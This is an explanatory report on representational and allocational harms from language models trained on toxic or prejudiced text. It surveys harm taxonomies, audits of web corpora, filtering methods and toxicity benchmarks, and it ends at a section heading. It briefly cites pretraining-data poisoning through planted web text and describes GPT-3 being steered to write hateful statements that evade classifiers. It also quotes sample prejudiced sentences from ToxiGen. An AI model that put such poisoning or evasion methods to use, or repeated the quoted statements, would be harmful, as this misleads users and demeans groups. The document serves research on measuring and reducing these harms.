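# Representational and Allocational Harms from Language Models Trained on Toxic or Oppressive Text

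## The kinds of harm, and how training text could cause them

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in very large collections of human writing. Some of that writing insults, threatens or demeans people, and a good deal more expresses unjust assumptions about them in polite language. Researchers who study whether models reproduce this abuse and these assumptions mostly sort the possible harm into two kinds. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for example by demeaning it, stereotyping it or leaving it out. Allocational harm, also called "allocative" harm, occurs when people in a group unfairly miss out on a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job.

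A chatbot does representational harm if, when asked for a joke, it tells one about women engineers being unable to read a circuit diagram. The joke portrays the whole group as less able, even though no one has lost a job because of it. A model that ranks applications for an engineering job does allocational harm if it places women below men with the same record. It can do this without producing any offensive text, and the applicants may never find out.

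*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool Amazon built to rank CVs, which marked them down for terms that referred to women, as in "women's chess club". The developers corrected for those terms, but the tool still disfavoured women because it had learned from the company's past hiring, and Amazon abandoned the project. The tool was a purpose-built classifier, not a general language model. The worry is that language models learn in the same way from a far larger record.

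### How good prediction can reproduce prejudice

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* that the model itself outputs only probabilities. A separate step draws tokens from these probabilities one at a time to produce the text that a user sees.

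Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developers run the model over a corpus of web pages, books and other writing, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They minimise the average of −log *p*(actual next token), called the "loss", which does not depend on whether a sentence is true, kind or fair.

Suppose, for example, that in some corpus the words "the surgeon put down" are followed by "his" 90% of the time and "her" 10% of the time. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 at that point (using natural logarithms), while an even-handed model that assigns 0.5 to each has a loss of about 0.69. Loss is the only measure that pretraining uses, so training will push the even-handed model towards the 90/10 split.

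The way a program chooses tokens can then make the bias worse. If it samples according to the model's probabilities, surgeons in its stories will be men about nine times in ten, as in the corpus, but if it always takes the most likely token, they will be men every time. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) suggest that always taking the most likely token may be one technical reason why models entrench majority norms.

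This argument is limited because prediction depends on context. A model that has learned the text of a hate forum well will give slurs a high probability after the opening of a hate-forum post and a very low probability in the middle of a recipe. Good prediction therefore implies that the model can produce hateful text and will tend to do so where such text is likely, but not that it will do so in response to an ordinary request. Ordinary prompts can, however, elicit politely worded prejudice, because ordinary sentences also contain it.

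Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, and on ratings from people or other models, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The well-known chatbots have all gone through this stage. When one of them produces a stereotype, the possible sources therefore include the pretraining text, the example answers, the raters' preferences, the developer's instructions and the user's prompt. The 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues covers only "raw" models, apart from a section on conversation, and its account of the cause fits base models best.

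Nobody can read millions of documents or outputs, so most of the research relies on toxicity classifiers, which are programs that score how toxic a text is likely to seem to readers. To build one, developers have people rate a large set of comments, then train a model to predict the ratings. The model gives any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and researchers count texts that score above a chosen threshold as toxic. The classifier they use most is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit.

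Such a score estimates how people react to wording, and reactions differ. Weidinger and colleagues found no single agreed definition of toxic speech. The definitions they collected cover profanity, insults, threats, attacks on identity, sexually explicit material, and speech that urges or is likely to provoke violence. "Queer" was long a slur, but many people now choose it for themselves. The same factual sentence can be sex education in one setting and profanity in another. Classifiers also flag the speech of marginalised groups too often. In this report, toxic text means text that insults, threatens, demeans or attacks people. In most studies, it means text that scores above a classifier's threshold. Oppressive text carries unjust assumptions about a group, whether or not its wording is rude. For example, "A family is a man and a woman who get married and have children" contains no word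 that a toxicity classifier is likely to flag, but it implies that a single mother and her child are not a family.

### The causal claim and its four risks

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, state the causal claim most explicitly. They list 21 risks from language models in six areas. They attribute the risks in the area covering discrimination, exclusion and toxicity to a single mechanism, the model "accurately reflecting natural speech, including unjust, toxic, and oppressive tendencies" in its training data. In their account, tracking patterns in language becomes a problem when those patterns are unjust, because a model that does better at its training objective may then cause more social harm. They say injustice gets into the data because past inequality shapes what people write and because some communities write more, or leave more of a record, than others.

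Under this mechanism they place four risks. The names below follow the 2022 paper, which replaced "toxic language" with "hate speech and offensive language".

The first harms on the list are social stereotypes and unfair discrimination. Stories generated by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, associated female characters with family and appearance more than male characters and portrayed them as less powerful. The same model often completed sentences about Muslims with references to violence. Some stereotyping is visible in a single answer, but some, which Weidinger and colleagues call "distributional", is visible only across many. For example, one fantasy story with a male villain is harmless, but a storytelling program that produces a thousand stories without a female villain has a pattern that no reader of a single story could detect.

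A language model could produce hate speech or offensive language even when the user has done nothing to invite it. In a made-up example from the 2021 report, a user asks "What should I do tomorrow?" and gets slurs in return.

An exclusionary norm is an assumption about what is normal that leaves some people out. Weidinger and colleagues give the definition of "family" quoted above as their own example. They take another from earlier work by the linguist Emily Bender and others, which is the habit of writing about women doctors as if "doctor" already meant a man. They also worry that a model trained on the language of one period keeps that period's norms, so it may preserve a usage that people are trying to change, or fail to reflect that a group has reclaimed a slur.

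The fourth risk is lower performance for some languages and social groups. In the report's hypothetical example, a user asks in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals, and the model answers that it does not know. When asked in English, it answers that dolphins breathe through lungs. A model can do badly with language used by a group, such as a dialect, or with facts about a group, such as Kurdish history compared with American history. Poor performance can also be hard to notice because users who get poor answers in their own dialect switch to the standard language and do not complain.

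The stated mechanism explains stereotypes, slurs and norms well, but it explains the Czech speaker's problem badly, because that problem arises when the model reflects Czech poorly. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to missing training data, and allow that the design of current models may also suit English better than other languages. Removing every hateful sentence from the corpus would not improve the answer about dolphins. Weidinger and colleagues also note that models can exaggerate small biases in their data, which accurate reflection of the training text does not explain either.

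They label a risk "observed" when there is already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" when there is none yet but they think it likely enough to deserve attention. All four risks are labelled "observed", but by 2021 people had mostly observed how models behaved on test prompts, and even that evidence was thin for exclusionary norms. The 2021 report relies on examples from related technologies: programs that match pronouns to names and assume two genders, an image cropper that favoured women's bodies over their heads, and face-recognition tools with no category for some trans people. The 2022 paper reports that GPT-3 itself tended to answer "America" where the right answer was a rare name, such as that of a town in Namibia. That is a real bias towards common answers, but very different from telling someone that their family does not count. For unfair decisions about people,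 the 2021 report's cases (medical algorithms, Amazon's tool) came from other kinds of machine learning. Its forecast that such unfairness was "set to recur" in language models was reasonable, but this had not yet been observed.

### Where the two kinds of harm come from, and a third

The distinction between representational and allocational harm predates current models. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach set it out in a 2017 conference paper, "The Problem with Bias". Crawford presented it to a much larger audience that December, in a keynote at the main machine-learning conference that Gizmodo reported. Engineers at the time used "bias" mostly for statistical error, such as a sample with too many people of one kind, and Crawford wanted them to look at what a system does to different groups. A table from the talk, reproduced in the online notes *bias i*, describes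 allocational harm as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harm as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise. Within two years, general guides to machine learning such as *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) were routinely using the distinction.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) applied the distinction between representational and allocational harms to 146 papers about "bias" in language technology, comparing the harms each paper gave as its motivation with those its methods addressed. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Fifty cited stereotyping, and 58 offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. About one paper in six named an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocational one, usually that stereotypes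 would eventually distort CV screening. Many of these papers used the allocational harm to justify the work without measuring it.

Blodgett and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, since people use language to label groups and keep them subordinate. A demeaning sentence is therefore worth preventing even if no one loses a job because of it. But the sentence is no evidence that anyone did, and anyone who claims that one leads to the other has to show it.

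The harm to the Czech speaker fits neither kind very well. Blodgett and colleagues had counted unequal performance as a representational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, made it a separate category. It uses the term quality-of-service harm, credited to Bird and colleagues, for harm that occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. People harmed this way feel shut out, have to do extra work to get the same result, or lose the benefit altogether. The paper also has categories for harm between people, such as harassment, and harm to society, and it divides allocational harm into lost opportunities and lost money.

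These headings overlap, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in roughly 80% of the articles they coded. For example, suppose a hospital hiring a head of surgery has a model summarise each application in one sentence. One candidate's CV is partly in Czech, and the model writes, "Dr Nováková is a warm and caring lady doctor who would be a great support to the surgeons."

"Lady doctor" treats "doctor" as male by default, which is an exclusionary norm. "Warm and caring" and "support" look like a stereotype of women, but one summary can't establish that, because the model may describe men as warm and caring just as often. "Support to the surgeons" also implies that she is not a surgeon herself. If the model skipped her record of operations because that part was in Czech, she has suffered a quality-of-service harm, which may well have caused the other problems in the summary.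 If the hospital then leaves her off the shortlist because of the summary, the harm is allocational too. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag the sentence. Cleaning the corpus might remove the phrase "lady doctor", which could come from old text, but it might not restore the missing operations, which would come from a lack of Czech text.

Representational harm can also occur without allocational harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, describe a loan applicant whom an algorithm marks as a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocational harm. But if the label was wrong and the applicant thinks less of themselves because of it, they have suffered a representational harm.

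### Where representational harm lies

The case of that loan applicant is disputed because researchers disagree about what representational harm is. Suppose a model generates the sentence "Gay men are not very masculine" in a batch of a million outputs, and nobody ever reads it. Accounts of representational harm differ on whether harm has occurred.

*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) defines representational harm as the systematic association of marginalised groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes in a pretrained model. Because this definition places the harm in the model itself, testing for it doesn't require readers. It would be enough to compare the probabilities the model gives to prejudiced and harmless sentences about the same group.

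In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) also examine a system's outputs, in this case descriptive tags that programs attach to photographs, but they say more about why outputs are harmful. In their account, an output does harm when it helps to reproduce an unjust social hierarchy, and it harms the standing of the whole group, including members who never see it. They list four ways an output can do this: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, and "reifying" it, which means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Even accurate outputs can do harm. The tags "people", "walking" and "street" are all correct for a photograph of a suffragist march, but they leave out what the march was about.

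Katzman and colleagues then sorted the available tests into five families, which apply to text with little change. A tester can look for outputs already known to be offensive, compare how often different groups get different descriptions, compare accuracy between groups, change one detail such as a name and see whether the output changes, or examine the model's internal representations. Each family can provide evidence about any of the four harms, so the type of test doesn't indicate which harm its designer had in mind, and no single test is decisive. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), which uses an earlier version of the same list, adds that such harms are theoretical constructs, which a tester can only infer from something observable.

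Chien and Danks think all this measures the wrong thing because most definitions of representational harm are "behaviorist". Such definitions list visible signs, such as a stereotyped output, and leave out the change in people's minds that makes those signs matter. Chien and Danks define representational harm as changes in what people believe, attend to and feel, where those changes may hurt someone. They give two arguments against defining harm by outputs alone. First, doing so assumes that people accept the negative associations they are exposed to, but readers reason and have experience of their own. Second, some negative associations are acceptable. A system that describes less-educated people as less creditworthy may be giving an accurate picture of the economy that policymakers could use.

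Chien and Danks propose a method closer to clinical psychology. In their example, a user talks with ChatGPT about football, and the model's list of stars leaves out women. A tester could give users a questionnaire before and after such a conversation, for instance the four-item Perceived Competence Scales or a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy. Chien and Danks acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which baseline questions to ask, that people will not fill in a form after every chat, that the questions may intrude on their privacy, and that some effects could take years to appear. They expect that testers will often have to infer the inner change from behaviour. In practice this brings back much of the reliance on behaviour that they object to, although as evidence of the harm rather than as the harm itself.

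In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to account for both a model's output and its effect, and to say exactly how the two relate. They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who treated utterances as actions. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters certain words, makes a request by uttering them and, if the request succeeds, gets the salt. Corvi and colleagues likewise distinguish the words a model produces, the act those words perform (stereotyping, demeaning or erasing), and the effect on the world, which is the harm.

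They define each act by how it treats similarity and difference. To stereotype is to present members of a group as similar to each other, different from outsiders, and sharing a trait that marks them as genuine members, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". Flattering stereotypes count too. To demean is to set a group apart in a way that takes power from it, without treating the trait as a mark of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". To erase is to disregard real differences, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing". All three sentences come from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset that researchers use to train toxicity classifiers. A tester using this approach would write annotation guidelines from the definitions and have people label outputs as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing. Studying less immediate effects, such as people withdrawing from public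 debate, requires following human behaviour over time.

Two testers with the same guidelines should be looking for the same thing, which is an advantage of this scheme, but it also has two drawbacks. First, Corvi and colleagues judge utterances one at a time, so they would miss the storyteller with no female villains. They acknowledge that their scheme would need adapting to deal with patterns across many outputs. Second, they hold that an output "entrenches" a harmful hierarchy at the moment the system generates it. This makes a sentence harmful even if no one reads it. Chien and Danks could fairly reply that the entrenchment is not really an effect, because it can't be observed apart from the act that is supposed to cause it.

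The evidence needed to show that training text causes harm depends on how harm is defined. An experiment might remove toxic text from a corpus and find that the resulting model produces fewer demeaning sentences. If the harm lies in the output or the act, this shows that the text contributed to harm. If it lies in people's minds, the experiment shows only that the text led to more demeaning sentences for people to read. The second standard seems right for claims about what happens to people, but the first is good enough for deciding whether a model is fit to release, because a developer can object to a slur without waiting for a long study of its effects on readers.

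### What people who test for these harms say they lack

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that the dispute has practical consequences. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, they interviewed 12 people between June and August 2024 whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. The participants knew about the public datasets, benchmarks and classifiers, but no tool had more than one or two users among them, and every participant had at some point decided against using one of these tools.

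Seven of the twelve participants complained that tools did not clearly define what they measured, or did not tie it to any existing theory. Others had stopped trusting tools after looking at the data. One found that many samples in a dataset meant for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained gendered words. Half were uneasy about any public benchmark, because its questions may have been in a model's training data and developers seldom disclose what they trained on. All twelve had rejected tools as too general for their own product. A list of stereotypes about race, for example, is of little use for testing an office assistant. Scores were also a problem. "You end up with a number," one participant said, and nobody can say at what value it becomes a cause for concern.

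Even a good tool might go unused, because some participants could not send customer data to an outside service, were barred from a dataset by its licence, or had no time to search for what already existed. Some said their employers gave them less reason to measure representational harm than other kinds, such as quality-of-service harm. Several put off measuring anything they had no plan to fix. The sample is small and probably skewed. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from cold emails to 73 practitioners, and they suspect that people with complaints were more willing to talk. The interviews therefore show what kinds of difficulty exist but not how common each is. Most participants had ended up building private tests, which suggests why companies' own results are hard to compare.

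### What needs evidence

For toxic or oppressive training text to harm people through a language model, the text must change the model, that change must affect the model's output, and the output must harm someone. Any of these steps might not happen.

Tracing harm to training text requires knowing how much hateful and prejudiced writing the corpora contain, and whether toxicity classifiers can detect the politely worded part. The best evidence that this writing affects a model would come from training the same model twice, with and without the suspect documents, because a finished model's stereotypes could have come from post-training or the prompt. After post-training, a prejudice can remain in a model's internal workings without ever reaching a user. It can also affect how the model judges a member of a group even when it is absent from the model's explicit statements about that group.

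The effect on people is the hardest part to establish. Showing allocational harm requires comparing the results for applicants who differ only in their social group, and knowing whether an employer or bank acted on the model's answer. To show representational harm, researchers have to measure what readers believed or felt before and after reading the model's output.

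## Hateful and prejudiced text in the training data

Most developers start building a pretraining corpus from Common Crawl, an organisation whose programs follow links across the web and save the pages they reach. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) reports that one release from late 2020 contained 2.6 billion pages. Developers then use other programs to select which of those pages a model will learn from.

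### From web crawl to corpus

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared training data for a recent large model. The company began with 245 billion raw pages, extracted the text from each page's code, and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. Classifiers picked out mathematics, code and other science, and a language-identification program divided the rest into English and other languages. The company then removed near-copies and filtered each group for quality. To tune the filters, it had another model score sample documents from 0 to 4.

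Most of these steps do not screen for hate. A racist essay in fluent English passes language identification, and removing duplicates still leaves one copy of a much-copied insult. Readers' comments can enter the corpus along with the article above them. People can also plant text on the web so that it reaches training corpora, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

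Many developers try to filter harmful text out of their pretraining data with methods such as lists of banned sites, lists of banned words, or toxicity classifiers. Reflection AI says it filtered out harmful content. C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, excludes every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities.

### How much toxic text the audits found

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the training corpus of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and a public imitation called OpenWebText. Each contains about 8 million English documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They counted a document as toxic if Perspective API scored it at 0.5 or more. By this measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText was toxic, compared with 4.3% of OpenAI's corpus, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums.

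OpenWebText includes each page's web address, so Gehman and colleagues could look up where on Reddit people had shared it. At least 212,000 documents, about 3%, came from links on forums that Reddit had banned or "quarantined" (put under restricted access). By matching documents between OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data, they showed that GPT-2 had learned from at least 40,000 pages shared on the quarantined forum r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned r/WhiteRights. These were pages that members linked to, often news articles, rather than the members' own posts, but they were still much more toxic than pages shared elsewhere on Reddit.

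Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate-speech detectors on a random sample of 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. The detectors flagged similar shares of the pages (4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4%), but they picked up different kinds of content. One, which counted words from a list, mostly found slurs. Another also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages that the remaining detector flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

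In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. A page urging hatred of a minority counted as "toxic", while a history of race riots counted as "topical".

| Corpus | Toxic, all kinds | Toxic, sexual | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
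|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Hateful and violent pages make up a very small share of all three corpora, but the share is no lower in the two filtered ones, even though filtering removed much of the pornography. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o made many errors on 491 pages that two experts had also labelled. It found only 61% of the pages promoting hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it put in that category did not belong there, often because they were news reports quoting someone hateful. Even so, a rate of 0.3% would mean three million pages in every billion.

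### Why the figures differ

Luccioni and Viviano's estimate for Common Crawl is at least 20 times Mendu and colleagues' estimate for the same source, probably mostly because the two studies counted different things. Detectors built for social media flag hateful wording anywhere on a page, including in a quotation. Mendu and colleagues assessed whether the page as a whole promoted hatred, and they counted pornography separately.

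The threshold matters just as much. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, 17.8% of pages contained at least one term from the list of hateful words, 6.4% had three or more, and 1.2% had ten or more. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) filtered a version of C4 with Perspective API at several thresholds. Filtering out everything that scored above 0.95 removed 2% of the data, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% and 0.3 removed 39%.

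That 24% is much higher than the 2.1% and 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues found with the same classifier at the same threshold. Part of the gap may arise because Longpre and colleagues left out C4's usual word filter. Their highly toxic documents were also about 2.5 times as long as the average, so if the 24% is a share of text, the share of documents would be lower, but still around 10%. A figure for "toxic text" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the corpus, the classifier, the threshold and the unit of counting.

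Unwanted content in web text also varies by language. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examined Chinese text from six Common Crawl releases between 2021 and 2026. "Pollution" reached 79.5% in one release, but most of it was adult content (68.7%), so the figure is a poor measure of hateful text.

### Well-written text can be toxic

Selecting well-written text may remove little of the hate in training data. One common selection method is to train a small language model on Wikipedia and measure its perplexity on each web page. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and a low value means that the page reads like Wikipedia. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 0.4% of the lowest-perplexity group and 3.1% of the highest-perplexity group. The difference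 was much smaller for hate. One detector flagged 5.8% of the lowest group and 5.7% of the highest, and the other two found only somewhat less in the lowest group.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell trusted text from random web pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, built two such classifiers and tested them on sentences that mentioned named people. Both kept a larger share of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged than of all sentences. The one trained with Wikipedia as its trusted text kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. The one trained with OpenWebText kept 55% and 69%.

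Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources, had better quality scores than less toxic ones. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and quality with the classifier from Google's PaLM model. Books were the most toxic source and ranked behind only Wikipedia in quality. They contain well-edited sentences, but also strong language and erotic scenes. Perspective API was trained on online comments, so it may well misjudge a villain's dialogue in a novel. But a developer who relies on quality scores will keep both that dialogue and any real abuse that is well written.

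### Prejudice in polite text

Oppressive text is harder to count because it need not be rude. Perspective API is built to catch rude or unreasonable comments that might drive people out of a conversation. "The engineers and their wives enjoyed the dinner" would not drive anyone out, but it implies that engineers are men. "She is deaf but has a good job" treats the job as a surprise. "Police are looking for two men, one of them Polish" gives a nationality only for the foreigner. A model trained on many sentences like the one about the dinner learns to expect "wives" after "the engineers and their".

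Some prejudice appears only across many texts. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles that mention Polish immigrants, and 600 of them are about crime. Every article may be accurate and fair, but a model trained on them will learn to associate the word "Polish" with crime, because newspapers rarely cover immigrants' ordinary lives. A classifier that scores articles one at a time would miss this pattern.

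Researchers can measure part of this pattern by counting who appears. Stranisci and Hardmeier matched names in English pages from an August 2024 crawl to entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. In samples of about 103,000 documents, they found an average of 128,000 mentions of people:

| Group | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 67% |
| Western women | 22,185 | 17% |
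| Men from formerly colonised countries or minorities | 15,272 | 12% |
| Women from formerly colonised countries or minorities | 5,292 | 4% |

"Politician" was among the five most common occupations for every group except Western women, whose list consisted of actors, singers and writers. The method finds only people with a Wikipedia page, and Stranisci and Hardmeier warn that their database has more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. Some of the imbalance therefore comes from Wikipedia rather than the crawl.

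Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, tried to grade prejudice by how openly a text expresses it. They used Llama 3.1 to label two million passages for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The passages came from out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A passage scored 1 if it implied a prejudice, 2 if it stated one without aggression, and 3 if it promoted hatred. Slurs did not count toward the score, so a passage could not score highly for its vocabulary alone.

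Violence was the most common problem. For each kind of bias, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0, and no more than 3% of passages in any collection received the top score. These rates seem low for books and newspapers of that period. One likely reason is that the scale rates what a passage says about a group, so a history that never mentions women would score 0. Arnett and colleagues also checked the labels against only about 15 human-annotated passages.

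They also found that a classifier trained on the modern web did badly on old text. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "army" and "fear". Word lists also failed. In one newspaper collection, for example, "bitch" always referred to a female animal.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, looked for prejudiced views instead of rude words. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to find, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." For each document *d* in a corpus built from C4 and other web text, they used a language model to calculate the probability of a statement *t* coming next:

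$$\log p(t \mid d)$$

One method selected documents for which a given statement was a likely continuation, because such documents probably expressed similar views. Perspective API scored most of the selected documents as non-toxic. Human raters also judged 83% of them harmless and only 9.4% harmful, so the Perspective scores do not prove that toxicity classifiers miss polite racism. The selected documents were still harmful more often than the remaining ones, of which just 0.7% were harmful. The method worked less well for sexism and homophobia than for politics, so it cannot show how much oppressive text a corpus contains.

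### Whose writing the web contains

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a very large corpus need not be diverse. Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries, people who face harassment on a site tend to leave it, and developers favour sources such as Reddit, where most users are men. Word filters then remove some of what marginalised groups write. Bender and colleagues concluded that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the corpora than in the population.

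Training data represents languages very unevenly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Reflection AI trained its 2026 model on seven times as much web text in English as in all other languages combined. The text available in a language may also cover a narrow range of subjects. *GlotCC* (2024) notes that almost all web text in some minority languages is religious.

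The evidence on age and sex is weaker. Luccioni and Viviano also say that Common Crawl over-represents young English speakers from developed countries, but they infer this from who has internet access and did not identify the writers. Reddit users, who skew male, chose the links for OpenWebText, but other people wrote most of the pages, so the skew does not show that young men wrote the text. English C4 draws heavily on Wikipedia, patents and American news, which suggests that professional and institutional writers wrote a large share of it.

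None of these audits tested whether hateful views are over-represented on the web compared with the population. That would require measuring the same views in a survey and in a corpus. Gehman and colleagues note that the toxicity rates they found are close to an earlier estimate for online content, 0.1% to 3%, and suggest that the corpora simply reflect the web.

### What developers disclose

All these audits depend on access to the training text, which outsiders seldom have for the leading models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that disclosure had become vaguer. After Bender and colleagues' paper, several teams published their filters and data. More recent reports mostly give a general description, and several, including those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, do not mention filtering the pretraining data for harm. In its Gemini report, Google said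 it removed harmful content "based on our policies".

Reflection AI's report is much more detailed. It gives the number of pages at each early stage and the mixture of its 23.8 trillion training tokens: 40% web text, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and a little of other kinds. GPT-3's training data was 82% web text, so an audit of Common Crawl covers a smaller share of this newer model's data. But Reflection AI identifies its web sources only as unnamed "third-party providers" and a selected part of Common Crawl, so an outsider cannot work out which pages were included.

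Anyone can search a public training corpus for hateful text. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text that a Swiss project had already filtered for its own model. Searches for terms from a list of slurs and insults still returned thousands of matches per term, on average, in German, French and Italian. The top results for one German phrase, roughly "shut your trap", included a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

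Only someone who can open the matching pages can tell a harmless match from real abuse. When a corpus is closed, outsiders cannot check how much hateful text the filters left in, how often each group appears and in what roles, or whether a stereotype in the model's answers was already in the training text.

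## Training experiments that add or remove toxic text

Reading a model's whole corpus would not show whether the hateful text in it causes hateful output. For example, Gehman and colleagues had OpenAI's early models GPT-1 and GPT-2 write without a prompt, and GPT-1 produced highly toxic text sooner. GPT-1's corpus also had a high rate of toxicity, which is consistent with toxic training text causing toxic output. But GPT-1 was trained on books and GPT-2 on web pages, which differ in many other ways, so the toxicity of the training text may not explain the result.

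Training the same model twice on different text removes those other differences. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines the causal effect of a property of the data as the measurable change in a model's behaviour after a controlled change to that property. By this definition, toxic text can be one cause of toxic output even if removing it doesn't eliminate that output. Because training starts from random numbers, even models trained on identical text differ slightly, so a small difference between one pair of models is weak evidence that the text caused it.

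### How researchers score toxic output

Most of these experiments use a test called RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built it by taking 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, and cutting each one in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, is the prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, because sampling gives a different continuation each time, and Perspective API scores the continuations for toxicity.

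Two figures summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the worst score that each prompt produced:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \max_{i}\ t(c_{p,i})$$

Here *P* is the set of prompts, *c* is the *i*-th continuation of prompt *p*, and *t* is that continuation's toxicity score. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

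Suppose a model continues each of two prompts four times. The continuations score 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.08 for the first prompt, and 0.12, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.05 for the second. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.41, the average of the two highest scores, 0.62 and 0.20. One of the two prompts led to a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one of the eight continuations was toxic. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test with the same design, also reports the average of all the scores, about 0.16 here.

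The two original figures therefore describe something close to a model's worst behaviour. With non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48%. A 2.6% chance per continuation would be enough to produce that figure over 25 attempts, so it doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's sentences were toxic. This is still a problem for a product that answers millions of people.

*ToxiGen*, a machine-generated dataset of statements about social groups, tests for less obvious abuse. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it by showing GPT-3 examples of hateful or harmless sentences about a group and having it write more of the same kind. The dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic, and 98.2% contain no slur or swearword. For some statements, a program steered GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxicity classifier would misjudge. One statement that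 existing classifiers tended to miss describes people as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". Researchers use the dataset to test whether a model can recognise toxic statements, and as prompts to see what the model writes next.

The scoring is a weak point. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves and agreed with Perspective API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for human-written web text. Exactly repeating the scoring will also soon be impossible, because Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

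### Filtering lowers toxic output and the ability to recognise it

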